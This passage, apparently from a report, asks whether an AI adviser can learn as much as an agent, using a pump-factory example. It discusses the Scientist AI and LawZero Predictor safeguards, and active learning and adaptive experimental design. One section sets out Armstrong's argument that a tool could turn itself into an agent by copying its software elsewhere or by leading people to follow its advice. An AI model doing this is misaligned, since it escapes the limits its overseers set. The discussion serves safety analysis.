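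Karnofsky was arguing about safety, but his description also covers gathering information, because *A* can be an observation. He had the tool propose what data to collect, and allowed that it might also take a few approved actions itself, such as looking things up through Google's API. He also thought people could stop reviewing some kinds of proposal once the process had proved reliable. Either change would let the tool gather some of its own data, making it a limited agent in this report's terms.

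### Why an adviser could learn as much as an agent

Suppose an adviser and an agent both believe that there is a 60% chance that supplier C's seals cause the leaks and a 40% chance that the old press does. Each considers two tests. Running C's seals on the day line points to the right cause 80% of the time, whichever cause that is, and inspecting the old press does so 70% of the time. Both systems score the tests by expected information gain:

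EIG(q) = H(θ) − E_x [ H(θ | x, q) ]

Here *q* is the test, *x* its result, *θ* the cause of the leaks, and *H* the uncertainty in bits, which starts at 0.97. The day-line test would reduce it to 0.70 on average, a gain of 0.27, while the gain from inspecting the press would be only 0.11. The calculation uses only the system's beliefs and the list of tests, so both systems put the day-line test first.

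The agent then runs the test on its rig, and the adviser's staff run it by hand. If the seals leak, Bayes's rule raises the probability that C's seals are the cause to 86%, whether a sensor or a member of staff took the reading. The two systems again have the same beliefs, so they choose the same next test, and this can repeat for as many rounds as needed. The same reasoning works if both systems rank tests by the value of information, using the same payoffs.

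The argument depends on three assumptions:

- **Faithful execution.** Staff run the test that the adviser recommended. If they fit supplier B's seals by mistake, the adviser will update on a test that nobody ran.
- **Complete reporting.** The adviser receives everything the agent would have recorded. If staff report only that some pumps leaked, and leave out that every leaking seal came from one carton, the agent will know to test that carton next and the adviser will not.
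- **Enough rounds.** Staff return for new advice as often as the agent would have chosen a new test.

How much learning is lost when people are slow or careless is an empirical question. Relying on an automated rig instead of a person could also lose information, since a worker at the press might smell burnt rubber that no sensor on the rig would detect.

The argument also assumes that the two systems start with the same beliefs and are equally good at choosing what to observe. Gwern disputes the second assumption, because he expects a system that has learned by acting to become better at choosing. The equivalence argument cannot settle that disagreement, because it shows only that a system that already knows how to choose need not carry out its choices itself. A developer could train a system as an agent and then use it as an adviser.

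### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a system of this kind is the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

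A theory's probability depends on how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be stated. Each extra bit in its description halves its starting probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable. Considering several theories helps a system choose experiments, because a system that had already settled on C's seals would have no reason to test the press.

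The system would propose experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty about the theories, people would perform or simulate them, and the results would join the dataset before the cycle repeated. There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to generate them, producing the more informative ones more often. A second network would quickly estimate how informative each experiment is.

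The second network would learn from simulated examples. The system picks an experiment, draws a theory according to its probability, and then draws a result that the theory predicts. It compares how probable that result is under the chosen theory with how probable it is on average across all theories. The logarithm of this ratio is the value that the network learns to predict. For the day-line test, the possible examples are:

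| Theory drawn | Result drawn | Probability of drawing both | Logarithm of ratio (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's seals | Leaks | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| C's seals | No leaks | 0.12 | −1.14 |
| Old press | Leaks | 0.08 | −1.49 |
| Old press | No leaks | 0.32 | 0.86 |

The average of the logarithms, weighted by how often each example occurs, is 0.27 bits, the same gain as before. The system can therefore rank experiments before anyone has run them. But the ranking is only as good as the theories. If the real cause is a faulty lubricant and no theory mentions lubricant, a test of the lubricant will look worthless, and an agent with the same theories would make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the search for theories can miss good ones, and suggest including every theory that human scientists have already proposed. They also note that researchers have tried these methods only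 on fairly short theories in particular domains.

### What is meant to keep it from having goals

Bengio and colleagues identify three components of agency: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to giving probabilities, and remove the goals.

The Scientist AI's main safeguard is a training objective that does not depend on events in the world. A system trained by reinforcement learning gets a higher reward by changing its surroundings, but the Scientist AI can improve its score only by adjusting its parameters to explain a fixed dataset better. Each question also has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting probabilities, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. This second safeguard fails if the question assumes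 something impossible, because any answer is then equally valid, so the system should reject such questions. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a goal over time.

They also explain how someone could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and including the resulting observations in the next question. The research cycle comes close to this, since its results also return to the system, but its purpose is to find out which theory is true, and people decide whether to run each experiment.

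LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since developed the design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call its central component the Predictor. They propose labelling most of its training text as claims people made, so that the Predictor has to work out whether a claim is true instead of learning to repeat it. They set requirements for this labelling but do not provide a finished method.

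They also make the rule about training stricter. Developers must not select or reward a Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers, even if what happens is that its forecasts come true. Under certain assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, dangerous Predictors would make up at most one in ten thousand after training. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but the result is only as strong as those reasons.

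The rule about training limits information gathering. Observations made after the Predictor is in use can be added to its dataset only for a later training run, so the system would get very few rounds if every test result had to wait for a new run. Staff could instead include the result in the background to their next question, which the design allows, but doing this repeatedly approaches the feedback loop that the 2025 paper warns about. An adviser of this kind may therefore have to either learn from fewer rounds than an agent or lose some of its protection against acquiring goals.

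LawZero does not expect people to carry out every step. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes separate code, open to human audit, that would handle searches and other tool use, and a guardrail that would withhold answers it rated too risky. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, similarly describes a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes installing a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

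A Predictor connected to code that runs its own searches forms a system that is an agent, as this report uses the term. LawZero says that its safety argument does not cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor, and that it is currently researching such systems. LawZero's design keeps Karnofsky's separation between calculating and executing, but lets software do some of the executing.

### Is advice agency under another name?

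Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the separation between tools and agents may not last. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more capable the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan might do this without making it explicit, for example by copying the software into another system or by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

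A commenter replied that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop would not create an agent that carried on afterwards. Armstrong answered that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. He was confident that this would happen in a simple made-up case, but accepted that it was unclear how far the case applied to real systems.

Armstrong's argument concerns goals in general. For the narrower goal of finding out why pumps leak, turning the adviser into an agent improves the plan only if the agent would learn something that people following the advice would not. If the three assumptions hold, the agent would learn nothing more, although it might save staff time. If staff often misreport results, giving the system control of the test rig could be good advice, but in that case the equivalence argument has already failed.

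Gwern raises a related problem with Karnofsky's example. When enough drivers follow the routes Google Maps lists, the traffic changes. Suppose 2,000 drivers can take either a motorway, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every hundred drivers on it, or a back road that always takes 30 minutes. If the app forecasts 20 minutes for the motorway and everyone believes it, they all take the motorway and the journey takes 40 minutes. The only forecast that stays correct after drivers respond is 30 minutes, with 1,000 drivers on each road. Gwern adds that choosing the best route for each driver separately can make traffic worse for everyone, and that people often accuse route apps of doing this, especially in Los Angeles.

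The design that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 tries to allow for this by having the Predictor forecast the effects of releasing its own answer. Code outside the Predictor then looks for an answer that would still be correct after release. If the code finds several, it must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, because an unexamined choice between self-fulfilling forecasts could steer events.

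They also give a mathematical example in which forecasts push a number up or down. To steer the number to +5, a Predictor would have to push it up whenever it was below 5, including when it was negative. A Predictor that meets their condition cannot do this, because an upward push at +3 would require an equal downward push at −3. But it could still steer the number towards zero.

Route advice shows that an adviser can have large effects without executing anything. That weakens Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer, but it supports the claim that advice is enough for learning. Drivers who follow the app's suggestions produce much the same traffic data as cars that the app controls directly. If every driver obeyed immediately and reported everything, the app could learn as much by giving advice as by controlling the cars.

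### Scoring tests and planning towards an end

One reply to Armstrong is that choosing the next test requires much less than planning how to reach a goal. An adviser that scores single tests takes a list of candidates, estimates what each would reveal, and recommends the best. Taking control of the test rig would score poorly because it reveals nothing about the seals. A planner compares whole sequences of steps, so it may rank taking control of the rig highly because of the tests this would allow later. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking their system for action plans could bring back some of the risks of agents, even if the system receives no reward for reaching the goal.

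But scoring tests one at a time can miss useful information. Suppose seals and grooves each come in two equally common sizes, and a pump leaks when its seal and groove do not match. Measuring either one alone leaves the chance of a leak at one half. Each measurement therefore has an expected information gain of zero, and an adviser that scores them separately would recommend neither. Measuring both shows for certain whether the pump will leak, a gain of one bit.

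The adviser can avoid this mistake by treating the two measurements as a single test, or by looking two steps ahead. Looking ahead is a form of planning, but it does not raise Armstrong's problem if every step on the list is a measurement. So what the system may propose matters more than how far ahead it looks. A short approved list is easy to check but may leave out the best experiment. The Scientist AI would invent its own experiments, so Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to reject dangerous ones. They would also rule out experiments that tamper with the system's own code or its sources of information.

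## How many observations choosing them saves

Advisers and agents both rely on choosing tests well, so the case for either depends partly on how many observations good choices save. Active learning researchers measure this by comparing the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy when it picks the examples and when they are chosen at random. Depending on the problem, letting the learner choose can reduce the number of labels from a million to twenty, or make no difference.

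### Halving the interval

Suppose the pump factory discovers that soft seals hold and hard seals leak. Hardness runs from 0 to 1, and the factory's seals are spread evenly over that range, but nobody knows the cut-off above which they leak. Measuring a seal's hardness is cheap, but the pressure test that shows whether it leaks is expensive. Each test gives a label, which tells the factory which side of the cut-off the seal is on.

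A passive learner tests seals at random. After *n* tests, the nearest tested seal on each side is about 1/*n* from the cut-off on average, so locating the cut-off to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 tests. An active learner starts with a seal of hardness 0.5. If that seal leaks, the cut-off is lower and the learner tries 0.25 next; if it holds, the learner tries 0.75. Every test halves the interval that could contain the cut-off, so after ten tests the interval is 1/1,024 wide, just under 0.001.

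To get its error down to ε, a learner needs about 1/ε labels if it picks points at random and about log₂(1/ε) if it picks them by halving, so the gap widens as ε shrinks. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the standard example of an exponential saving. In Sanjoy Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning*, a problem that takes a million random labels takes about 20 chosen ones.

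The saving applies only to labels. The learner still needs on the order of 1/ε unlabelled seals to choose from, or it may have none close enough to the cut-off. It must also know in advance that there is a single cut-off. Otherwise, it could infer nothing about a seal of hardness 0.9 from testing one of hardness 0.5.

### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Halving works because the seals lie on a line with an obvious midpoint. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a more general method in 1994, now often called CAL, which works for any set of candidate rules as long as one of them is always right:

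1. Start with every rule that could be correct. For the seals, this means every possible cut-off.
2. Take the next unlabelled example, in whatever order the examples arrive.
3. If all the surviving rules give it the same label, record that label without asking.
4. If they disagree, ask for the label and discard every rule that got it wrong. Then return to step 2.

Suppose a seal at 0.3 held and one at 0.7 leaked. The cut-off must then lie between those two values. A seal at 0.2 must hold, so the learner doesn't test it. A seal at 0.6 could hold or leak, so the learner tests it. If it leaks, the cut-off must lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

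CAL does nearly as well as halving here, even though it does not look for the most informative example. If the cut-off is at 0.5, CAL tests about 14 of the first 1,000 seals on average and infers the other labels. A new seal needs a test only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier seal on its side. The chance that the *t*-th seal needs a test is about 2/*t* after the first few seals.

How much CAL saves depends on how quickly the disputed region shrinks as the surviving rules improve. The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this:

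θ = sup_{r>0} P( DIS( B(h\*, r) ) ) / r

Here *h\** is the correct rule, and *B(h\*, r)* contains every rule that differs from it on at most a share *r* of the examples. *DIS* is the set of examples on which at least two of those rules disagree, and *P* is the share of all examples in that set. The coefficient θ is the largest value of the ratio over all *r*. For the seals, the rules within *r* of the correct one place the cut-off up to *r* too low or too high. *DIS* therefore contains a share 2*r* of the seals, and θ is 2.

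A small coefficient means that nearly correct rules disagree about few examples. When it is large, each surviving rule may be wrong about very little, but between them they dispute almost everything, and CAL has to ask about nearly every example. Dasgupta gives the general comparison, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors:

CAL: θ *d* log(1/ε)    Random labels: *d*/ε

The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the set of rules is. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way, and it equals 1 for a single cut-off. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) also considers problems where the coefficient rises as the target gets stricter. If the coefficient rises no faster than log(1/ε), most of the saving remains.

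### When one class is rare

The saving can disappear even when every label is correct. Suppose seals leak only within one narrow band of hardness, which could be any of 1,000 bands that each contain 0.1% of the seals. Testing a seal from the wrong band rules out only that band. Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no method of choosing seals avoids this problem. To have an even chance of finding the faulty band, the learner must test seals from about 500 bands, which is the same order of magnitude as random labelling requires. The disagreement coefficient is 500, because any two of the possible rules give different labels to only 0.2% of the seals, but every seal gets different labels from at least two of the rules.

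A wider band is much easier to find. If it contains 10% of the seals, about ten random tests will find a leaking one, and two halving searches of about ten tests each will then locate the band's edges. In general, finding a band that contains a share *w* of the seals takes about 1/*w* tests, and locating its edges takes an additional number proportional to log(1/ε).

Finding the band takes the same number of observations however precisely the learner wants to locate its edges, so choosing observations does reduce the total when the learner needs enough precision. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2012) proved more generally that when labels contain no errors, anyone can convert a passive method into an active one that needs fewer labels once the accuracy target is strict enough. But for a very narrow band, that target may be far stricter than the factory needs.

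Learners that can design their own examples also have to search for the rarer class. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) examined learners that can ask about any point, including points that no dataset contains. When the boundary between classes is flat and the data follow a bell curve, its method needs about min{1/*p*, 1/ε} + *d* · polylog(1/ε) queries, where *p* is the rarer class's share, ε is the error tolerance, *d* is the number of dimensions, and polylog means a power of the logarithm. The paper shows that this is close to the minimum possible. An agent that could make a seal of any hardness would therefore still have to search for the range of hardness that fails.

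A single known leak would end that search at once, and the factory's customer returns may contain one. Old records can show where to start, and chosen tests can then find the edges. Gwern's image classifier already has one photograph of a cat, so it is past the hardest stage.

### What noisy labels do to the saving

So far we have assumed that one of the rules is always right. But real seals of the same hardness may sometimes leak and sometimes hold, so even the best cut-off will make mistakes. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule, and let ε now be the error the learner will accept beyond ν.

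*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proved that, for any set of rules with a VC dimension *d* above 1, some problems force an active learner to ask for at least *d*ν²/ε² labels, up to a constant. The corresponding figure for labels on randomly chosen examples is *d*ν/ε². An earlier result by Kääriäinen gives ν²/ε² for a single cut-off. The table evaluates these rates at ε = 0.001, leaving out *d* and the constants, except that the first row uses the noise-free rates.

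| Error rate of the best rule (ν) | Chosen labels | Random labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 5% | 2,500 | 50,000 | 20 times |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 20% | 40,000 | 200,000 | 5 times |

With noise, an active learner needs fewer labels than a passive one by a fixed factor of about 1/ν, however strict the target. If ε is made ten times smaller, the active learner needs three or four more labels when there is no noise, but both learners need a hundred times as many when there is. At an error rate of 10%, the active learner with noise needs ten times more labels than a passive learner would need without it.

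The problem that Beygelzimer and colleagues constructed for their proof shows why. With ν at 10% and ε at 0.001, about 80% of the examples have an obvious label, and each of the rest gets one label about 51% of the time and the other about 49%. Finding out which label is more likely at those odds takes on the order of 10,000 observations, and choosing the examples carefully does not reduce that number. The active learner saves observations only by skipping the obvious 80%, so the saving in this problem is about fivefold. The table shows a tenfold saving because the rates leave out constants.

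For many years, nobody knew whether a learner could save even this fixed factor on every problem. Earlier guarantees multiplied the number of labels by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, which could cancel the saving. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed that multiplier from the leading term, which dominates when the target is strict. For every set of rules, that term is smaller for active learning by a factor proportional to ν. So noise greatly reduces the saving but does not eliminate it, though it may be too small to notice when even the best rule is often wrong.

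These lower bounds describe the worst case, in which the noise is concentrated where the learner most needs to test. If a faulty pressure gauge instead misread 10% of tests at random, whatever the seal's hardness, the learner could run each test seven times and take the majority result. Completing the ten halvings would then take 70 tests, with about a 97% chance of getting every step right. Seals near the cut-off that really do leak half the time are harder to deal with, because repeated tests keep giving mixed results.

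Sometimes the user does not need an answer for examples whose labels are close to a coin flip. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes a method that declines to classify them, which restores the exponential saving. The factory manager might accept this, since staff could reject any seal marked "unclear".

### Why choosing can do worse than random

An active learner can always choose examples to label at random, so the best active learner never needs more labels than the best passive one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) makes this argument, and Gwern's "trivial proof" that an agent can match a tool uses the same reasoning. But the most widely used methods offer no such guarantee, including uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples that the current model is least sure of.

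Dasgupta's survey shows how choosing which examples to label can go wrong. The examples form four groups along a line, with 45% in each outer group and 5% in each inner group. The first few random labels probably all come from the outer groups, so the learner draws its boundary through one of the inner groups and asks for labels only there. It is wrongly confident about the other inner group and never asks about it. Its error rate ends up at 5%, and more labels do not lower it, even though a rule with a 2.5% error rate exists.

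CAL does not apply here, because even the best rule makes mistakes. Dasgupta describes a later version that tolerates such errors and avoids the trap by keeping every rule that could still be the best, instead of relying on one. Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed a method that selects each example at random, with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules' predictions differ. It then gives more weight to selected examples that had a lower chance of selection. An example with a 10% chance counts ten times if selected, so no region drops out of the calculation.

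In experiments, the savings were useful but closer to twofold than a hundredfold. One version of this method learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s about as well as a passive learner while asking for less than a third of the labels. On five other standard datasets, a simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower than the passive learner's to 0.8 points higher.

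Choosing may also bring no benefit early on, because a learner trained on few labels cannot identify which examples would help. Dasgupta simulated a problem with ten measurements per example, where the best rule had an error rate of 5%. Choosing made no difference until the error rate had fallen to about 8%. After 50 labels, however, the active learner was as accurate as the passive one would be after about 500. One setting in the simulation depended on already knowing the best rule, so the result shows what is possible rather than what a user would get. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) found a similar pattern with real models that estimate blood flow. Random selection did best with up to 32 training samples, and chosen samples did better at 64 and 128.

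### Neural networks and examples chosen by another model

Results with neural networks were less favourable. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) trained three kinds of model to classify text from four datasets, such as film reviews and customer reviews. They trained each model on labels for 10% or 20% of the available examples, selected either by uncertainty sampling or at random. Over the 24 comparisons, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy by an average of about 0.3 percentage points, with individual results ranging from 1.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Some active learning method usually beat random selection on a given dataset, but the successful method differed from one dataset to another. Someone starting a new project could not know in advance which to use, and finding out would require the labels that active learning was meant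 to save.

They also tested what happens when one model chooses the examples and another learns from them. This matters because a labelled dataset often stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. Across the 48 such comparisons, accuracy averaged about 0.3 points lower than with random selection. A set of examples that reduces one model's uncertainty may leave out examples that would help another, and it no longer represents the population it came from.

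The results were better for tagging names of people, places and organisations in text. Choosing which examples to label matched or beat random selection in every comparison, by up to 1.7 points, including when a different model had chosen the examples. The largest gain was from 73.8 to 75.5, with 10% of the examples labelled. Random selection reached 77.6 with 20% labelled, so choosing helped about as much as labelling a third more random examples.

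Later language models share much of their design, which may make it easier to reuse a dataset. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that examples chosen by one model were generally suitable for another, though it warns that the gains can vanish or reverse when the two models learn in different ways. If the same holds for advisers and agents, a log of well-chosen tests would keep most of its value after the system that chose them is replaced.

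### Results with language models since 2025

Language models already know a great deal from their training text, so chosen examples may add less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in preference training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge marks the better one in each selected pair, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. One group of models trained on random pairs, and the other on pairs chosen by an active method. This method picked the prompts where the model was most uncertain, then the pairs whose two answers it scored most differently.

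Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the active method barely improved how often judges preferred the trained model's answers. With one judge it did worse than random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's answers are varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it most of what it needs.

The active method did help one weak model, Gemma-2B, avoid a large loss of accuracy. When it was trained to give harmless answers using random pairs, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs failed badly. With chosen pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. The experiment tested only one way of choosing pairs, so other methods might do better.

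Choosing which examples to label made a much larger difference in *Smart Cuts* (2025), where CodeBERT, a language model trained on program code, learned to detect security flaws. The study measured success with F1, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were correct. Averaged over ten rounds of labelling, F1 was 61.5% higher in relative terms with the best method than with random selection, and 45.9% higher with another version. Both versions also used information about which examples the model found hard to learn, and this improved on ordinary active learning at nearly every stage. That fits the theory, since labels are largely wasted on examples the model cannot learn from.

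It is hard to say which of the two results is more typical, partly because studies compare themselves with random selection in different ways. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, notes that reported results for random selection differ by as much as 13% between studies using the same dataset and settings, so a gain of a few points over a single random run could be luck. The review also reports that choosing often fails to beat random selection when the learner has very few labels, when it picks a large batch at once, or when the data it will face differ from the data it chose from.

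### How large a saving to expect

Choosing observations can realistically cut the number needed a hundredfold when a few well-understood quantities determine the answer, the labels are reliable, and the learner has already seen an example of each outcome. Finding the hardness at which seals start to leak could meet all three conditions. When the labels are noisy and the rule is only approximately right, the reduction is more likely to be threefold at most, and there may be none. If the factory asked an engineer to label 200 photographs of worn seals for a model that already recognises most kinds of wear, 200 random photographs could easily be as useful as 200 chosen ones.

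This gives some support to the view that existing records are enough, because choosing tends to help less once a model has learned most of what the examples could teach. But in all these comparisons, the passive learner gets random examples from the situations it will later face, whereas the factory's records hardly ever show C's seals without the old press. Even randomly chosen new tests would eventually separate the two causes.

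## Whether each experiment must wait for the last result

The halving search for the hardness cut-off saves tests by picking an informative seal each time and by using the last result to choose it. Staff could work through a list of well-chosen tests on their own, but if each test depends on the last result, they may have to return to the adviser every time. To separate the two effects, statisticians compare an adaptive design, in which later observations depend on earlier results, with a fixed design, in which the experimenter chooses every observation beforehand.

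The 2024 review *Optimal experimental design* traces the field to agricultural experiments in the early twentieth century. Those researchers had a practical reason to prefer designs fixed in advance, because a crop takes a season to grow and waiting for one plot's harvest before planting the next would have taken decades.

### Measuring what an experiment should reveal

Comparing designs requires a common scale. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed one for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world instead of to reach a decision. His measure is the expected information gain that the pump factory's adviser used to rank its two tests. The same number comes from looking at the uncertainty about the result *x* of a test *q*, instead of the uncertainty about the unknown quantity θ:

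EIG(q) = H(x | q) − E_θ [ H(x | θ, q) ]

The first term is how uncertain the result is now, and the second is how uncertain it would be to someone who already knew the truth. Before the day-line test, the chance of a leak is 56%, so the uncertainty about the result is 0.99 bits. Someone who knew the real cause would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty, because the test points to the right cause only 80% of the time. The difference is 0.27 bits, as before. A good experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the truth. A coin toss is also hard to predict, but knowing why the pumps leak would not help predict it, so its gain is zero.

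*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) proves that the expected information gains from successive experiments add up to the expected gain from the whole series, so fixed and adaptive plans can be compared by the same measure. The best adaptive plan always scores at least as high as the best fixed plan, because a fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores its results. The size of the advantage depends on the problem and can be zero.

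### When results do not change the plan

Suppose the flow through a worn seal rises in a straight line with water pressure, which runs from 0 to 1. Staff can take four readings, each with the same amount of random error, and want to know the slope of the line. The variance of their estimate is:

Var(slope) = σ² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

Here σ² is the variance of a single reading, the x_i are the four pressures, and x̄ is their average. If staff space the readings evenly, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the sum in the denominator is 5/9. If they take two readings at each end, it is 1. Even spacing therefore gives 1.8 times the variance, and staff would need about 1.8 times as many readings to match the second plan.

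The formula does not contain the readings, so the best pressures for the other three readings stay the same whatever flow staff measure first. An adviser could hand over the whole plan at the start and do as well as an agent that waited for each result.

The same is true of every linear model with Gaussian noise of a known size, where each reading is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities plus an error that follows a bell curve. A surprising reading moves the estimate, but the remaining uncertainty depends only on where staff took the readings. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, apply this to a network of 46 temperature sensors in a research laboratory and another of 357 traffic sensors along a Californian highway. In their model, the temperature at one sensor doesn't affect which sensor to consult next, and the only reason to change the plan is that a sensor has failed.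 They cite an earlier proof that, if failures are independent, the best fixed plan still achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive one.

These results assume the model is right. Two readings at each end cannot show whether the line bends in the middle, and someone who suspects a bend might want to see a few readings before placing the rest. Seeing earlier results before choosing the next test also helps when nobody knows how noisy the readings are, or when the aim is to find the best of several suppliers. A supplier that is far behind after ten tests needs no more testing, even if the noise is Gaussian.

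### Two guessing games

In other problems, waiting for each result makes a large difference. Suppose one player picks a number from 0 to 1,023 and another has to find it with yes/no questions.

If the guesser may ask anything, ten questions are enough, and the guesser can write them all down beforehand because none depends on an earlier answer. Each of the 1,024 numbers has its own ten-digit binary code, so the guesser asks whether the first digit is 1, whether the second digit is 1, and so on. The factory could find one faulty seal among 1,024 in the same way. Staff would give every seal a binary number and run ten pressure tests, each on all the seals with a 1 in a particular position. If a test loses pressure, the faulty seal's number has a 1 in that position.

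Now suppose the guesser may ask only "Is it above *x*?" An adaptive guesser still needs ten questions, because each one can halve the remaining range. A guesser who must fix the questions beforehand needs 1,023 to be sure of the answer, because each pair of neighbouring numbers requires its own question. For example, only "Is it above 500?" separates 500 from 501. Golovin and Krause show that when every answer is equally likely, a fixed list has at most an even chance of success after a quarter of the possible questions.

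In either game, each answer gives at most one bit of information. Each answer about a binary digit adds new information regardless of the other answers. But most questions in a fixed list of thresholds are wasted, because anyone who learns that the number is above 500 also knows that it is above 400. Choosing each threshold based on earlier answers avoids this waste and so makes up for the poorer choice of questions.

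The search for the hardness cut-off is a threshold game, even when staff test seals in groups. A group leaks when its hardest seal is above the cut-off, so testing the group gives the same result as testing that seal alone. An agent has a large advantage here over an adviser that staff consult only once, although running the tests in a few batches would provide much of that advantage.

### Reacting only by stopping

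Sometimes an experimenter repeats the same experiment and only has to decide when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

Suppose C's seals leak in either 10% or 30% of pressure tests on the day line, and the factory wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong figure. A leak is three times as likely if the rate is 30%, so each leak multiplies the evidence for the 30% rate by 3. Each sound seal multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Staff start at 1 and stop when the product goes above 19 or below 1/19. A fixed test with the same error limits needs 41 seals. Wald's test needs roughly 20 on average if the true rate is 30% and 25 if it is 10%.

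Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the saving for an idealised version in which evidence accumulates continuously. When the two kinds of error have the same limit, the test saves between 36% and 75% of the observations, and the saving grows as the limit gets stricter. It saves 41% with a limit of 20%, 51% with a limit of 5%, and 64% with a limit of 0.1%. Even a 70% saving requires a limit of about two in ten million, so savings close to 75% are impractical.

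The saving can almost disappear when the two error limits are very small and very different. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains that the test may even need more observations than a fixed one when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, because the evidence then drifts without reaching either stopping threshold. In the idealised problem, the test takes about 25% longer on average than the fixed one when the error limit is 0.1% and the truth is exactly halfway between the hypotheses.

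Staff could run Wald's test from a printed card. They must react to every result, but they don't need to consult the system again, because the card lists what to do in each case. The same is possible for any adaptive plan that somebody can work out in advance. A complete plan for ten yes/no tests has up to 1,023 points at which staff must look up what to do next, which is too many for a card but very few for a computer.

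### Choosing one test at a time

Finding the best adaptive plan is usually much harder than following it. The planner must consider every possible result of every possible test, then every test that could follow, and so on. A greedy policy avoids this by choosing the test that looks best now, observing the result, and choosing again.

Golovin and Krause identified a condition, adaptive submodularity, under which this shortcut is safe. It requires that the expected benefit of any test never rise as more results come in. If, in addition, no test is expected to do harm, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best policy with the same number of tests. With twice as many tests, it achieves at least 86% of that value.

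The system may not always pick the best test available, perhaps because its beliefs are slightly wrong. If every test it picks is at least half as good as the best one, it is still guaranteed at least 39%. These figures are worst cases, and the greedy policy did better than its guarantee in Golovin and Krause's sensor experiments.

Ruling out hypotheses meets the condition when test results contain no errors and the benefit of a test is the total probability of the hypotheses it eliminates. A test can only eliminate hypotheses that remain, so its benefit shrinks as the list gets shorter. The earlier example of seals and grooves in two sizes does not meet the condition if the aim is to predict a leak, because measuring the groove doesn't help until somebody has measured the seal, and then it shows whether there will be a leak.

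Golovin and Krause also prove that, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false, no reasonably fast method can guarantee coming anywhere near the best policy for the general problem. Their proof uses a treasure hunt in which certain tests together encode the treasure's location in a complicated way. How much an adviser or an agent can benefit from reacting to results is therefore limited by how well the system can plan.

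### Training the policy beforehand

Choosing one test at a time can also be slow, because after each result the system must update its beliefs and then search for the experiment with the highest expected information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues describe this calculation in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) as a main reason so few people have used such methods. Estimating the gain requires an average in which every term contains another average. With the usual method, making the estimate ten times more precise takes about a thousand times as much computing, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average.

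Deep Adaptive Design, or DAD, moves the work to before the experiment. Foster and colleagues train a neural network to choose experiments by letting it practise on simulated ones:

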